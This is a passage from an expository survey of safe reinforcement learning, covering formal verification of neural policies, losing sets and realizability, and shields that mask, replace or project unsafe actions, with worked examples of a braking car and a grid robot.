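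Amir and colleagues showed that verifying many trained policies can turn up one that obeys all the required rules. Of their 780 policies, 28 obeyed all three collision rules, and 24 of those were trained with PPO. Two of the PPO policies also obeyed three rules against getting stuck turning in place. The developers could then compare how much clear space each of the two needed before it would drive forward. One needed twice as much as the other, so the one that needed less would take shorter routes. A deployer who needs only these six rules doesn't need a fallback, because the chosen policy never breaks them.

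If other training runs had the same pass rates, a developer would need about 80 policies for a 95% chance that at least one obeys the collision rules, and nearly 1,200 for the same chance that one obeys all six. With PPO alone, about 30 would be enough for the collision rules. These figures are rough because the policies came in families of five from the same random seed, so they aren't independent. Still, they may explain why Corsi and colleagues, a year after the thesis, could check hundreds of policies and find none that passed. Even if 250 policies all fail, the true pass rate could still be around 1%.

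The developer also needs a formal verifier to select the policy. When Amir and colleagues replaced theirs with a gradient-based attack, a much faster search that follows the network's slopes towards bad outputs, it found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations. A policy that passes only the faster search may still have violations that the search missed.

When no candidate passes, the developer can still rank them by violation rate, the share of the input space on which a policy breaks its rules. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli proposed this measure in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020). It shows differences that success rates don't. *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021) compared policies for a water drone. The most successful policies from one seed broke a certain rule on about 9.3%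 of the relevant inputs, while those from another seed never broke it.

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli stress, however, that the violation rate behind the ranking isn't the probability of a failure in use, because a policy receives some inputs far more often than others. Jumping World, for example, had bad inputs that never came up in 120,000 actions. A useless policy can also have a low rate. In their experiments, the agents broke few rules early in training because they stayed still or hardly moved. On the navigation task, violations then increased again around episode 25,000, when the robot began to take shorter paths closer to obstacles. It had learned to reach its target long before then.

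Ranking helps a deployer who can tolerate some failures, and Corsi suggests accepting policies within a stated tolerance. But ranking can't help a deployer who needs the rule to always hold, because even the best of several failing policies picks a forbidden action on some inputs, and the deployer is no better off on those inputs.

### Narrowing the conditions of use

A verdict applies only to the inputs in the precondition, so a policy that fails over a wide range of inputs may pass over a narrower one without retraining. A rule that holds on a set of inputs also holds on every subset, so a developer can search for the widest limits under which the proof succeeds.

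Yang and colleagues automate such searches. Their tool varies a number in the rule to find where the verdict changes. In one of their examples, the network's output should be above 0 whenever its input is positive. The search finds that the output is guaranteed only to be above −5, and later in training, above −2. This example relaxes the limit on the output, but the same method works for limits on the inputs. It needs few queries because each one halves the remaining range. Amir and colleagues used a similar search to measure how boldly their robots drove. Seven queries are enough to locate a distance between 0.18 and 1 metre to the nearest centimetre.

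The difficulty is keeping a running system within the range that the proof covers. Suppose a car's policy fails a braking rule overall, but the verifier proves that the policy obeys the rule at every speed up to 10 m/s. In this example the car can only hold its speed or brake, so if it starts at 10 m/s or less, it never leaves the proven range. The deployer only has to enforce that limit on the starting speed and needs no fallback afterwards.

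Suppose the proof covers all speeds but only distances above 30 metres. The car leaves that range by driving forward. At 30 metres it needs an action from another source, but if it arrives at 20 m/s, braking will no longer prevent a crash.

Narrowing the input range works when something outside the policy enforces the limits, such as a speed limiter or a fence around a warehouse floor, or when a closed-loop proof shows that the policy's own actions never lead outside them. For a robot in an unknown building, the deployer can't enforce limits on the lidar readings, because they don't control where people leave chairs.

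### Keeping the old controller

Developers often build a neural policy to replace a controller that already works. If the new policy fails verification, they can keep the old controller, and nobody is worse off than before. When the old controller is still available and safe enough, the deployer has a fallback, and I see no good safety argument against using it.

Going back to an older controller has drawbacks. Corsi notes that learned policies often outperform hand-written ones at navigation without a map, so the deployer would give up the improvement that motivated the project. Some tasks have no earlier controller. Where one exists, it may have a long record of use but no formal proof, so the deployer is comparing a policy with known violations to a controller that nobody has checked as strictly. The deployer could instead run the new policy and switch to the old controller when necessary,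 but would need a way to decide when to switch, and the old controller would have to handle the state in which it takes over.

### A gate before deployment

Blaming a verifier for not supplying actions may also seem unfair. Corsi compares verification to the licence a person needs before driving a car. An examiner who fails a candidate has done the job properly and doesn't have to drive in the candidate's place. Similarly, a verifier that stops a dangerous policy from being deployed has succeeded, even if nothing is deployed instead.

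Developers built verifiers to check fixed policies, so the lack of a safe action is not a defect in the tool, and "do not deploy" is a clear instruction. But verification is much stricter than a driving test, which many people pass because it samples less than an hour of their driving and tolerates small errors. A verifier checks every permitted input and tolerates no violations. When hardly any policy meets that standard, a deployer who accepts the result will often have nothing to deploy, and one under pressure to deploy something may be tempted to ignore it.

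The argument is therefore wrong if it means that a negative verdict leaves a deployer with no options. They can look for a policy that passes, restrict where the policy runs, keep an older controller or call off the deployment, and in some cases one of these solves the whole problem. The argument does hold for a deployer who wants to run a particular policy under conditions in which it is known to fail. Neither the verdict nor the counterexample gives that deployer a safe action, and training more policies may not produce one that passes. The safe action has to come from something that accounts for the consequences of each available action.

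## When a safe alternative action exists

Whether a safe action exists depends on the current state and what the system can physically do from there. The policy affects this only through its earlier actions, which helped produce that state.

### Unsafe states, unsafe regions and the losing set

The losing set contains the unsafe states, plus every state from which the car will end up in one no matter what it does. An unsafe region depends on the policy, so retraining can remove it or move it. But the losing set stays the same until someone changes the car, for example by fitting better brakes.

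Kresse and colleagues call a set of states C controlled invariant if it contains no unsafe states and every state in C has an action that keeps the system out of unsafe states during the step and leaves it in C at the end. A system that starts in C can stay there forever by choosing such an action at each step. The largest controlled invariant set, C*, contains all the states from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. They define the losing set as all states outside C*.

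A safe action avoids unsafe states during the step and ends in C*. Such an action exists exactly when the system is outside the losing set. Every state in C* has one by definition. A state in the losing set cannot have one, because it could then be added to C*, which is already the largest set that meets the definition.

Other researchers use different names for the same sets. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) calls a state "dangerous" if the environment can force a failure from it, and calls the set of safe states the winning region. Control engineers call the set of dangerous states a backward reachable tube, usually with a time limit. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) distinguishes this tube from a backward reachable set, which includes only states that can reach the target exactly when the time limit ends. Safety analysis needs the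 tube because a crash after two seconds counts even if the limit is ten.

### One step ahead or many

The car's stopping distance is v²/10, so if it brakes from now on, it stops with

m = d − v²/10

metres to spare. If m is negative, it hits the wall.

Braking for a second doesn't change m. From a speed of 5 m/s or more, the car covers v − 2.5 metres in that second, and its stopping distance shrinks by the same amount, (v² − (v − 5)²)/10 = v − 2.5. Keeping the speed lowers m by v, because the car gets v metres closer and its stopping distance stays the same. The losing set is therefore every state with m below zero. Braking is safe whenever m is at least zero, and keeping the speed is safe only when m is at least v.

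When the car is 45 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s, m is 5. If it keeps its speed, a second later it will be 25 metres from the wall but need 40 metres to stop, so it will no longer be able to avoid a crash. If it brakes instead, it will be 27.5 metres away at 15 m/s and need 22.5 metres to stop, so it will still have 5 metres to spare.

At 30 metres and 20 m/s, neither action can prevent a crash. Keeping the speed leaves 10 metres, and braking leaves 12.5 metres at 15 m/s, which is 10 metres too few to stop. The definition treats the two actions alike, but a car that brakes all the way hits the wall at 10 m/s instead of 20, with a quarter of the energy. Könighofer and colleagues say that a system needs a fallback strategy for states outside the winning region, and suggest either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available.

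Now suppose a filter checks each action the policy proposes and rejects it only if the next state would be unsafe. At 20 m/s, its verdicts compare with the truly safe actions as follows:

| Distance to the wall | Safe actions | Actions the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m or more | keep speed, brake | keep speed, brake |
| 40 m to just under 60 m | brake | keep speed, brake |
| above 20 m, below 40 m | none | keep speed, brake |
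| above 17.5 m, up to 20 m | none | brake |
| 17.5 m or less | none | none |

At 45 metres the filter accepts the fatal action, keeping the speed, and it does so again at 25 metres. At 5 metres, two seconds after the mistake, it rejects both actions, but even full braking would only slow the car to about 19 m/s before impact.

A filter that looks further ahead does better, but how far ahead it must look depends on the speed. At 20 m/s with just under 60 metres left, it must look five seconds ahead, through one second at constant speed and four of braking, before it can reject keeping the same speed. At 30 m/s it must look seven seconds ahead. A filter that already knows the losing set only has to look one step ahead, to check whether the next state is in that set.

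### Safety as a game

The car's speed, distance and action determine its next state exactly. Most systems are less predictable, so researchers treat safety as a game between two players. The controller picks an action, the environment picks any result that the model allows, and the controller loses if the system ever enters an unsafe state. For a drone, researchers can treat the wind as the opponent, because a controller that wins against the worst wind the model allows is safe in any wind the model covers.

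An action is safe in this game only if every result the environment could pick lies outside the losing set. Over time, this means there must be an action that, whatever its result, leaves another safe action available, and so on at each step.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the game with a drone on a grid, where a southwest wind can push it off course. If the drone chooses north, it may end up one cell north or northeast. If it chooses east, it may end up one cell east or northeast. In one cell next to a building, the wind can push the drone into the building whether it chooses north or east, so that cell is dangerous even though the drone hasn't hit anything.

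The algorithm computes the losing set backwards. It starts with the unsafe states, then adds every state where each action has a possible result in the set so far. It repeats this step until a round adds no states. The resulting fixed point is the losing set. In the drone example, successive rounds add the cells from which the wind can force a collision in one, two and three steps.

The same procedure works for the car, where each action has only one result. At 20 m/s, the first round adds every distance up to 17.5 metres, because the car would reach the wall within a second even while braking. The second round extends this to 30 metres, the third to 37.5, and the fourth to everything below 40. Later rounds add nothing at this speed. These are the distances the car covers in one, two, three and four seconds of braking. A car with a top speed of 50 m/s would need ten rounds, one for each second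 it takes to stop.

On a finite model, the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions, and Könighofer and colleagues say that current methods can handle billions of states. But adding variables quickly pushes the number of states past that. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 states for the car's two variables and a trillion for a system with six.

In continuous time, engineers solve an equation instead of filling in a grid. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes the usual version, which assigns each state a value equal to the worst-case margin of safety when the controller and the disturbance both play optimally. For the car, that value is m. The disturbance can depend on the control applied so far but not on later control inputs. This gives the disturbance a slight information advantage and makes the result conservative.

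A larger range of possible results means a larger losing set. If the brakes deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s², depending on the road, the worst-case stopping distance becomes v²/8, or 50 metres at 20 m/s. At 45 metres the car now has no safe action, although braking would still stop it in time on a dry road. In the game, a losing state is one where the controller can't guarantee safety, even if a crash is unlikely.

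If the range is wide enough, the losing set covers every state and no action is safe anywhere. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that can't rule out a collision if other aircraft fly very irregularly. The usual solution is to accept some risk and count an action as safe if the best possible behaviour afterwards keeps the probability of failure within the next h steps below a chosen limit.

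Under this weaker definition, a policy can exceed the failure limit even if every action it takes is acceptable. Suppose one action fails 10% of the time, an alternative never fails, and the limit is a 10% chance of failure over four steps. The risky action is acceptable at the first step because the system can use the alternative afterwards. The same reasoning makes it acceptable at every later step, but a policy that takes it all four times has about a 34% chance of failing.

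### Realizability

A designer usually starts from rules about actions, such as "don't turn right if something is close on the right", rather than from a losing set. Each rule may be sensible, but together they can forbid every action. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield "proper" if in every state it can supply an action that satisfies all the rules.

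Formally, they write the rules as a condition φ(a, o, h), where a is the action, o the observation and h whatever the shield remembers of the past. A proper shield is a function that takes the policy's proposed action together with o and h and always returns an action for which φ is true. Such a function exists exactly when

for every o and every h, there is an a such that φ(a, o, h) is true.

This property, called realizability, is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only that some combination of o, h and a makes φ true. For the car, the rule "don't hit the wall in the next second" is satisfiable because the car is far from the wall in many states, but it is not realizable because no action prevents a collision when the car is 5 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s.

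Replacing that rule with "m must not be negative after this action" doesn't help on its own, since no action obeys this either at 30 metres and 20 m/s. The new rule becomes realizable once the designer assumes that m isn't negative to begin with. Braking then always obeys the rule, and because it leaves m unchanged, the assumption still holds at the next step. A designer who can't guarantee that the car starts outside the losing set can't get a proper shield from any set of rules.

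Kim and colleagues check realizability before deployment. In their main test, a robot has to reach a target in a rectangular room it hasn't been in before, with obstacles in random places. It has 23 lidar beams covering the full circle and receives its position, its heading and the target's location. In each step it turns and then moves forwards or backwards, by amounts the policy chooses from a continuous range.

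Under the collision rules, the robot may not turn right if any lidar reading is below that beam's threshold, which is calculated from the robot's shape and its largest possible turn. The same goes for left turns. If a beam detects something in the strip the robot would drive through, the forward step must be shorter than the distance to it. The robot has no momentum in this model, so it can obey all these rules by standing still, unless it is already touching something. Rules that look one step ahead are therefore enough for the robot, but not for the car.

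However, a robot that stands still never reaches its destination, and the researchers found that the collision rules alone often left it moving back and forth until time ran out. They added a rule against loops. The shield stores recent steps and stops the robot from repeating an action it recently took in the same place. Since positions and actions are continuous, the shield sorts them into cells and treats two actions in the same cell as the same. Because the loop rule prevents the robot from waiting indefinitely, someone has to check that the rules never conflict.

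Before running that check, the researchers tried nine versions of the shield for 500 episodes each and counted the episodes in which it found no permitted action:

| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

This pattern is expected, because a longer memory bans more actions and coarser cells make each ban wider. The version with 100 steps and 30 cells never ran out of actions in 500 episodes, but it failed the formal check for realizability because some combinations of observation and memory leave no permitted action.

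The two results are compatible, as they are when a policy passes its tests but fails verification. The robot may run out of safe actions too rarely for 500 episodes to show it, or only on combinations that never occur in practice. A designer who keeps this version has no guarantee that a safe action will always exist, but rejecting it may mean giving up a shield that would have worked.

When a check fails, the designer has to change the rules. Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements if possible, but that is hard without knowing which ones conflict. Several of the same researchers followed up with *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025), which reports that shields are often unrealizable because the specification contradicts itself. Their method writes the rules out over successive time steps to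 find a simple explanation of the conflict. For the robot, the obvious remedy is to relax the loop rule, since breaking it wastes time but doesn't cause a crash.

### Results with a realizable shield

For the remaining experiments, Kim and colleagues used a version that had passed the check, apparently the one with 13 steps and 30 cells. (Their text says 30 steps and 13 cells, but none of the nine versions has those values.) They tested two fully trained policies, two from partway through training, and one of the trained policies with its lidar data removed, though the shield still had the lidar. Each entry below gives the percentage of runs that reached the target and the percentage that ended in a collision, over 500 runs.

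| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with closest safe turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Moderate A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Moderate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Expert A without lidar | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

In the last column, the shield chooses the permitted action whose turn is closest to the one the policy proposed.

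The collision rules prevented every crash and barely reduced the performance of the four sighted policies. The loop rule improved those policies by only two or three percentage points, which for most of them is within the variation between random seeds. The benefit of a safe action is clearer for the blind policy. With the collision rules alone, it never crashed but reached the target in only 40% of runs. Choosing the closest safe turn raised its success rate from 47% to 69%.

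With the loop rule on, the blind policy still collided in about 1% of runs. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to partial observability and say that more lidar beams would prevent them. With 23 beams, neighbouring ones are almost 16 degrees apart, so at a distance of one metre the gap between them is about 27 centimetres, wide enough to fit the corner of an obstacle. More beams would narrow the gap but not close it. The proof of realizability therefore guarantees only an action that is safe according to the lidar readings.

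In another version of Particle World, four agents have to cross to the opposite side while keeping a minimum distance from each other, and the shield has full information. Without the shield, four models collided in 34% to 47% of runs and succeeded in 53% to 66%. With it, none collided and they succeeded in 93% to 97%. The improvement is partly due to a weak baseline, because the unshielded agents weren't trained to avoid collisions and a single collision ended the run as a failure. But the absence of collisions with the shield fits the explanation that the robot's remaining crashes came from what it couldn't detect.

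### When nobody can compute the losing set

A short formula describes the car's losing set, and the backward algorithm can always compute the losing set for a finite grid. But no algorithm can compute the set exactly for many realistic hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, like a car that changes gear or a thermostat that turns a heater on.

The basic question, called reachability, is whether a system that starts in a given state can ever reach a target. If the controller has only one action and the outcome is certain, a state is in the losing set exactly when the system reaches an unsafe state from it. A program that computed losing sets for all hybrid systems would therefore also answer the reachability question.

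*Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models (Full Version)* (2020) explains the classical proof that no program can decide reachability for every hybrid system. For any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, one can build a hybrid system that has an accepting run exactly if the machine eventually halts. A program that decided reachability for every hybrid system could therefore decide whether any Turing machine halts, which no program can do. Another proof shows that the problem is also undecidable for systems that have to tolerate small deviations, so the result doesn't depend on infinitely precise motion, which doesn't exist in the real world.

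*Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (2013) reviews results showing that reachability can be undecidable even for fairly simple systems. It is decidable when the only continuous variables are clocks, but not if the clocks can be paused. It is also decidable for a point moving through a plane divided into regions, with a constant velocity in each region, but not for the same kind of system with three or more variables.

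For some of these systems, a program can at least confirm the bad cases. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) lists reachability for linear hybrid automata as semi-decidable, which means that a program can find a run into the target if one exists but may search forever if none does. The deployer most wants a definite answer when no such run exists.

Realizability has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues write their rules in a logic that can refer to a variable's previous value, which means the realizability check may never finish. They avoid this by rewriting the rules so that the present state and action determine the next value. The check is then certain to finish, but the method requires deterministic dynamics, at least for the variables that matter for safety.

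Undecidability matters less in practice than it might seem to, because a deployer doesn't need the exact losing set, only a controlled invariant set that contains the starting state. For the car with reliable 5 m/s² brakes, the rule "stay where d is at least v²/8" defines such a set. At 20 m/s, the rule keeps the car at least 50 metres away, though 40 would be enough, so the car sometimes brakes earlier than necessary but never crashes.

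An estimate of the losing set that is too large therefore restricts the policy more than necessary, while one that is too small is dangerous because it permits actions that lead to the losing states it omits. The filter that looked one step ahead made the worst mistake of this kind, since it counted only the unsafe states as losing. Kresse and colleagues also start with a set that is too small and enlarge it during repair, but they check the repaired policy again before certifying it.

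### Unknown dynamics and hidden states

All of this assumes that someone knows how the system responds to each action. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is seldom true in practice. A developer can estimate the dynamics from data, but treating the estimate as exact can make an unsafe action look safe, because rare failures may be missing from the data.

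Their method keeps a range of probabilities for each transition, chosen to contain the true one with high confidence. An action counts as safe only if it remains acceptable under the worst values in those ranges. In their experiments, shields built on single estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement, while theirs met it. Few actions qualify when data are scarce, but the ranges narrow as data accumulate, and more of the safe actions become available to the policy. The guarantee still depends on the model's list of states and possible transitions, and Könighofer and colleagues note that shields in general offer no protection against hazards the model leaves out.

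Noisy sensors also reduce the choice of actions that can be proved safe. Suppose the car's instruments read 45 metres and 20 m/s, but the distance may be off by 2 metres and the speed by 1 m/s. The car could be 43 metres away and moving at 21 m/s, in which case it would need 44.1 metres to stop. Braking is provably safe at a reading of 20 m/s only if the distance reads at least 46.1 metres, even though 40 metres would be enough with perfect instruments.

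For the car, braking is always the best choice. Hidden information can do more damage when different states require different actions. Suppose a vehicle is approaching an obstacle that it can pass on only one side, and its sensors can't detect which side is open. Steering toward the gap is safe in either case, so both states lie outside the losing set. But the controller has to choose the same action for both states, and neither steering left nor steering right is safe in both, so it has no action it can rely on.

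To choose safe actions with incomplete sensor information, a controller has to consider every state consistent with what it has observed so far. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing policies for such problems is hard and sometimes undecidable. They suggest approximating the set of safe actions from below, so that the shield permits only actions that can be proved safe from the available information. Such a shield may permit no action in a state where a controller with better sensors would still have a safe one.

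## Shields that replace unsafe actions

When a neural policy chooses an unsafe action, a shield replaces it with a safe one, which a verifier's yes-or-no answer doesn't provide. The shield doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it can be used with a network that failed verification or is too large to verify.

### From circuits to learning agents

The idea comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues considered circuits that are too complex to verify, or that come from another company without source code. They proposed leaving the design unchanged and attaching a small circuit that corrects its outputs whenever they would break one of a few critical rules.

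Bloem and colleagues used the example of a traffic light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. A real controller might take account of car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but only three rules are critical. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not pass from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. A circuit that always showed red on both roads would obey all three rules, so they required two things of a shield: correctness, meaning that the rules always hold, and minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes an output only if necessary and as little as possible.

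Earlier methods for enforcing rules on running software could halt the program or delay its actions until those actions were shown to be safe. A traffic light has to show something at every moment, so its shield must correct an error at once, without knowing what comes next. The shield may also be unable to tell which output was intended. If the farm road has green and the controller then gives green to both roads, the intended output could have been green for the farm road or red for both. The shield keeps track of both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. After an error, it may depart from the controller's output for at most k steps in a row. If the controller makes a second error in that time, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits its departures from the controller's output.

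*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions and so can do damage during training as well as afterwards. These shields also need a model of the environment, because a rule such as "don't crash" is about the consequences of an action. The traffic light's shield needed no model of the traffic because its rules were about the lights themselves.

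### Building a shield step by step

Take a robot on a grid of three by three tiles. The top right corner is hot, and so are the two tiles next to it, top middle and middle right. The other six tiles are cool. At each step the robot moves north, south, east or west, and if it drives against the outer wall it stays where it is. It may cross hot tiles, but it must never spend more than two steps in a row on them. (Alshiekh and colleagues used a similar rule for a robot that may not stay on a bomb for more than two steps.)

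The designer first writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

G ¬(hot ∧ X hot ∧ XX hot)

G means "always", X means "at the next step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula means that the robot is never on hot tiles for three steps in a row.

A program then turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that stores only what it needs to check the rule. Here it stores the number of consecutive steps on hot tiles, which can be 0, 1 or 2. A cool tile resets the count to 0, and a third consecutive hot step leads to an error state.

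The model of the environment comes next, which for this robot is a list of where each move leads from each tile. The program combines the model with the automaton by pairing every tile with every count possible there. Each of the six cool tiles can only have a count of 0, and each of the three hot tiles can have a count of 1 or 2, which makes 12 pairs plus the error state.

The program solves the safety game on these pairs with the same backward algorithm that finds the losing set. The first round adds the corner with a count of 2, because every move from there ends on a hot tile. The second round adds nothing. The shield then stores, for each pair, the moves that stay outside the losing set:

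| Tile | Steps in a row on hot tiles | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Any cool tile | 0 | all four |
| Top middle | 1 | north, south, west |
| Top middle | 2 | south, west |
| Middle right | 1 | east, south, west |
| Middle right | 2 | south, west |
| Corner, if the robot starts there | 1 | south, west |
| Corner | 2 | none |

Standing in the corner breaks no rule, but the shield never lets the robot enter the corner from outside, because the robot could only arrive there on its second hot step and its third would then be hot too.

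Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close again. Computing the shield from the combined game, which has 602 states, took less than a second.

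The tank example also shows why a learned policy might be useful even when every safe action can be computed. The agent had to run the tank's heater with as little energy as possible, but it did not know at first how energy use depends on the water level. The shield's model contained only the flow rates and the valve rule. The agent learned how the water level affects energy use by trial and error within the permitted actions, and it found the best policy considerably sooner than an agent without a shield. In a driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed.

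### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 47 papers by how the method changes the agent's action.

With masking, the shield removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses from the rest. This requires a verdict on every available action and a policy that can take the mask into account.

After the policy chooses an action, the shield checks it and replaces it if it is unsafe. The replacement may be a random safe action or a fixed emergency action such as braking. This method works with a policy that has already been trained and needs only one safe action per state. In a variant by Alshiekh and colleagues, the policy outputs a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the first safe one.

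Projection also happens after the policy proposes an action, but it picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. It needs a measure of distance between actions, so it suits steering angles better than a choice between "left" and "right".

Choosing the nearest safe action can leave very few safe actions at the next step. Suppose the car could brake at any strength up to 5 m/s². It is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, which gives it 10 metres to spare, and the policy proposes not to brake. Projection picks the mildest braking that is still safe, about 2.3 m/s². A second later the car has no distance to spare, and full braking is the only safe action until it stops. If the shield had replaced the proposal with full braking, the car would have kept its 10 metres and the policy would have had a choice at the next step.

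Krasowski and colleagues observed this effect in their experiments. Projection often left only a small set of safe actions for the next step, and the set shrank quickly when the agent proposed several unsafe actions in a row. Small rounding errors also made some of the projection problems unsolvable, so projection needs its own fallback.

### The benchmark and later results

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane. The drone has six state variables and two controls, and random disturbances push it. All three methods used the same set of safe states. The researchers trained agents with four learning algorithms, one of them in two versions, and ran each of these five setups with ten random seeds, for a total of 50 training runs per method on each task.

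The shielded agents never broke the safety rules, while the unshielded agents kept breaking them even after their learning had levelled off. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with a random safe one earned the highest average reward of the three methods and required the fewest interventions. Penalizing the agent for each unsafe action it proposed raised the reward further, above the unshielded agents' average.

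The ranking is weaker evidence than the safety result. Nobody had previously used masking with continuous actions, and Krasowski and colleagues devised a version that treats the safe actions as a box with the same centre as the full range, which can rule out many safe actions. Projection's numerical problems hurt its performance. Both tasks consist of keeping something steady, and the researchers called for tests on more complex ones.

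A later result favours staying close to the policy's proposal. Kim and colleagues' blind robot policy reached its target much more often when the shield chose the closest safe turn. Their policy was already trained, whereas the agents in the benchmark were still learning. A likely explanation is that a learner benefits from trying random safe actions, while a trained policy's proposal contains information about where the target is, and a nearby action preserves some of it. If so, a deployer with a trained policy shouldn't rely on the benchmark's ranking.

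In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) leave the choice of replacement action to the user. They suggest a fixed action (such as braking), the least risky action available, or the safe action with the highest estimated reward. The last option seems the natural choice for a policy that scores every action, as the Turtlebot's does, but their training experiments used masking instead and didn't test it.

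### Shields that accept some risk

Now suppose the robot's wheels can slip on hot tiles, so each attempt to leave one has a 10% chance of failing. A shield that allows no risk has to ban hot tiles altogether, since two slips in a row would keep the robot there for a third step.

A probabilistic shield permits an action if its risk is below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

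risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each one, and r(s′) is the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve from there. Entering the top middle tile has a risk of 10% × 10% = 1%, because the robot would have to slip twice. With a threshold of 5%, the shield permits it. If the robot slips once, even its best moves have a risk of 10%, so no action qualifies. The shield then permits the least risky ones, which are south and west.

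The threshold applies to each action separately, so acceptable risks can add up over a run. If a robot visits the hot tile 100 times and tries to leave immediately each time, every entry passes the check, but the robot has about a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once.

A shield could keep a record of past risks, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that even this has a limit. (Markov decision processes, or MDPs, are models in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities.) The proof uses a small example, retold here with doors. A coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, and the designer accepts a 50% risk of failure. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one room, either one, is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always fails.

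Suppose the robot is in room 1 and heads for the fatal door. If the shield intervenes, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If it never intervenes in room 1, it must always intervene in room 2, where it will interfere with the other acceptable policy. The right decision depends on what the policy would have done in the room where the robot isn't, which the shield cannot observe. So for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, in some systems no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with at least one acceptable policy. When the limit is zero, an ordinary shield enforces it without interfering with any acceptable policy.

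Heck and colleagues describe three compromises. An optimistic shield assumes the policy would have behaved as safely as possible elsewhere. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but the overall risk can exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the policy would have behaved as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It stays within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that allows no avoidable risk. The third kind chooses arbitrarily, for instance by permitting the fatal door in room 1 and banning it in room 2.

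They build this third kind gradually. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds an action that the policy proposed, as long as the worst policy it would then permit stays within the limit. In their tests, these shields respected the limit and blocked much less than the other safe shields. The update has to wait until the episode ends, because a shield that updated immediately would permit the fatal door in whichever room the robot entered, and the robot would always die.

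### Learning the model from data

Most developers don't know the probabilities that a probabilistic shield needs. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate them while the agent trains. The developer has to know which states each action can lead to, but not how often it leads there. Like Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, Brorholt and colleagues use a range for each probability and by default assume the worst values in those ranges. The program recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

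They tested the method in five simulated environments and repeated each configuration 100 times. In one, crossroads, the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but dangerous. In another, gravity, it collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that it must not crash into. The shield's threshold was a 5% risk within a fixed number of steps, called the lookahead. The table gives the final policy's average reward and its share of unsafe episodes.

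| Lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the crossroads agent took the dangerous road and failed exactly as often as an agent with no shield. The 5% threshold covered only the steps within the lookahead, which was shorter than the road. In the gravity environment, the agent became steadily safer as the lookahead grew, but it lost most of its reward.

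A long lookahead doesn't always keep the risk under the threshold. In a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe even when the lookahead was longer than the whole episode. The shield usually found no action that met the threshold, so it had to permit the actions closest to the safest one.

Learning the model this way also involves unshielded actions. A cautious shield blocks actions it has no data on, which prevents the agent from collecting that data. Brorholt and colleagues therefore had the agent choose randomly from all actions, including blocked ones, in about one step in 20. This helped the agent find better routes in two of the environments. But a developer whose system must not fail even once during training would have to collect the data another way.

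### Toolkits

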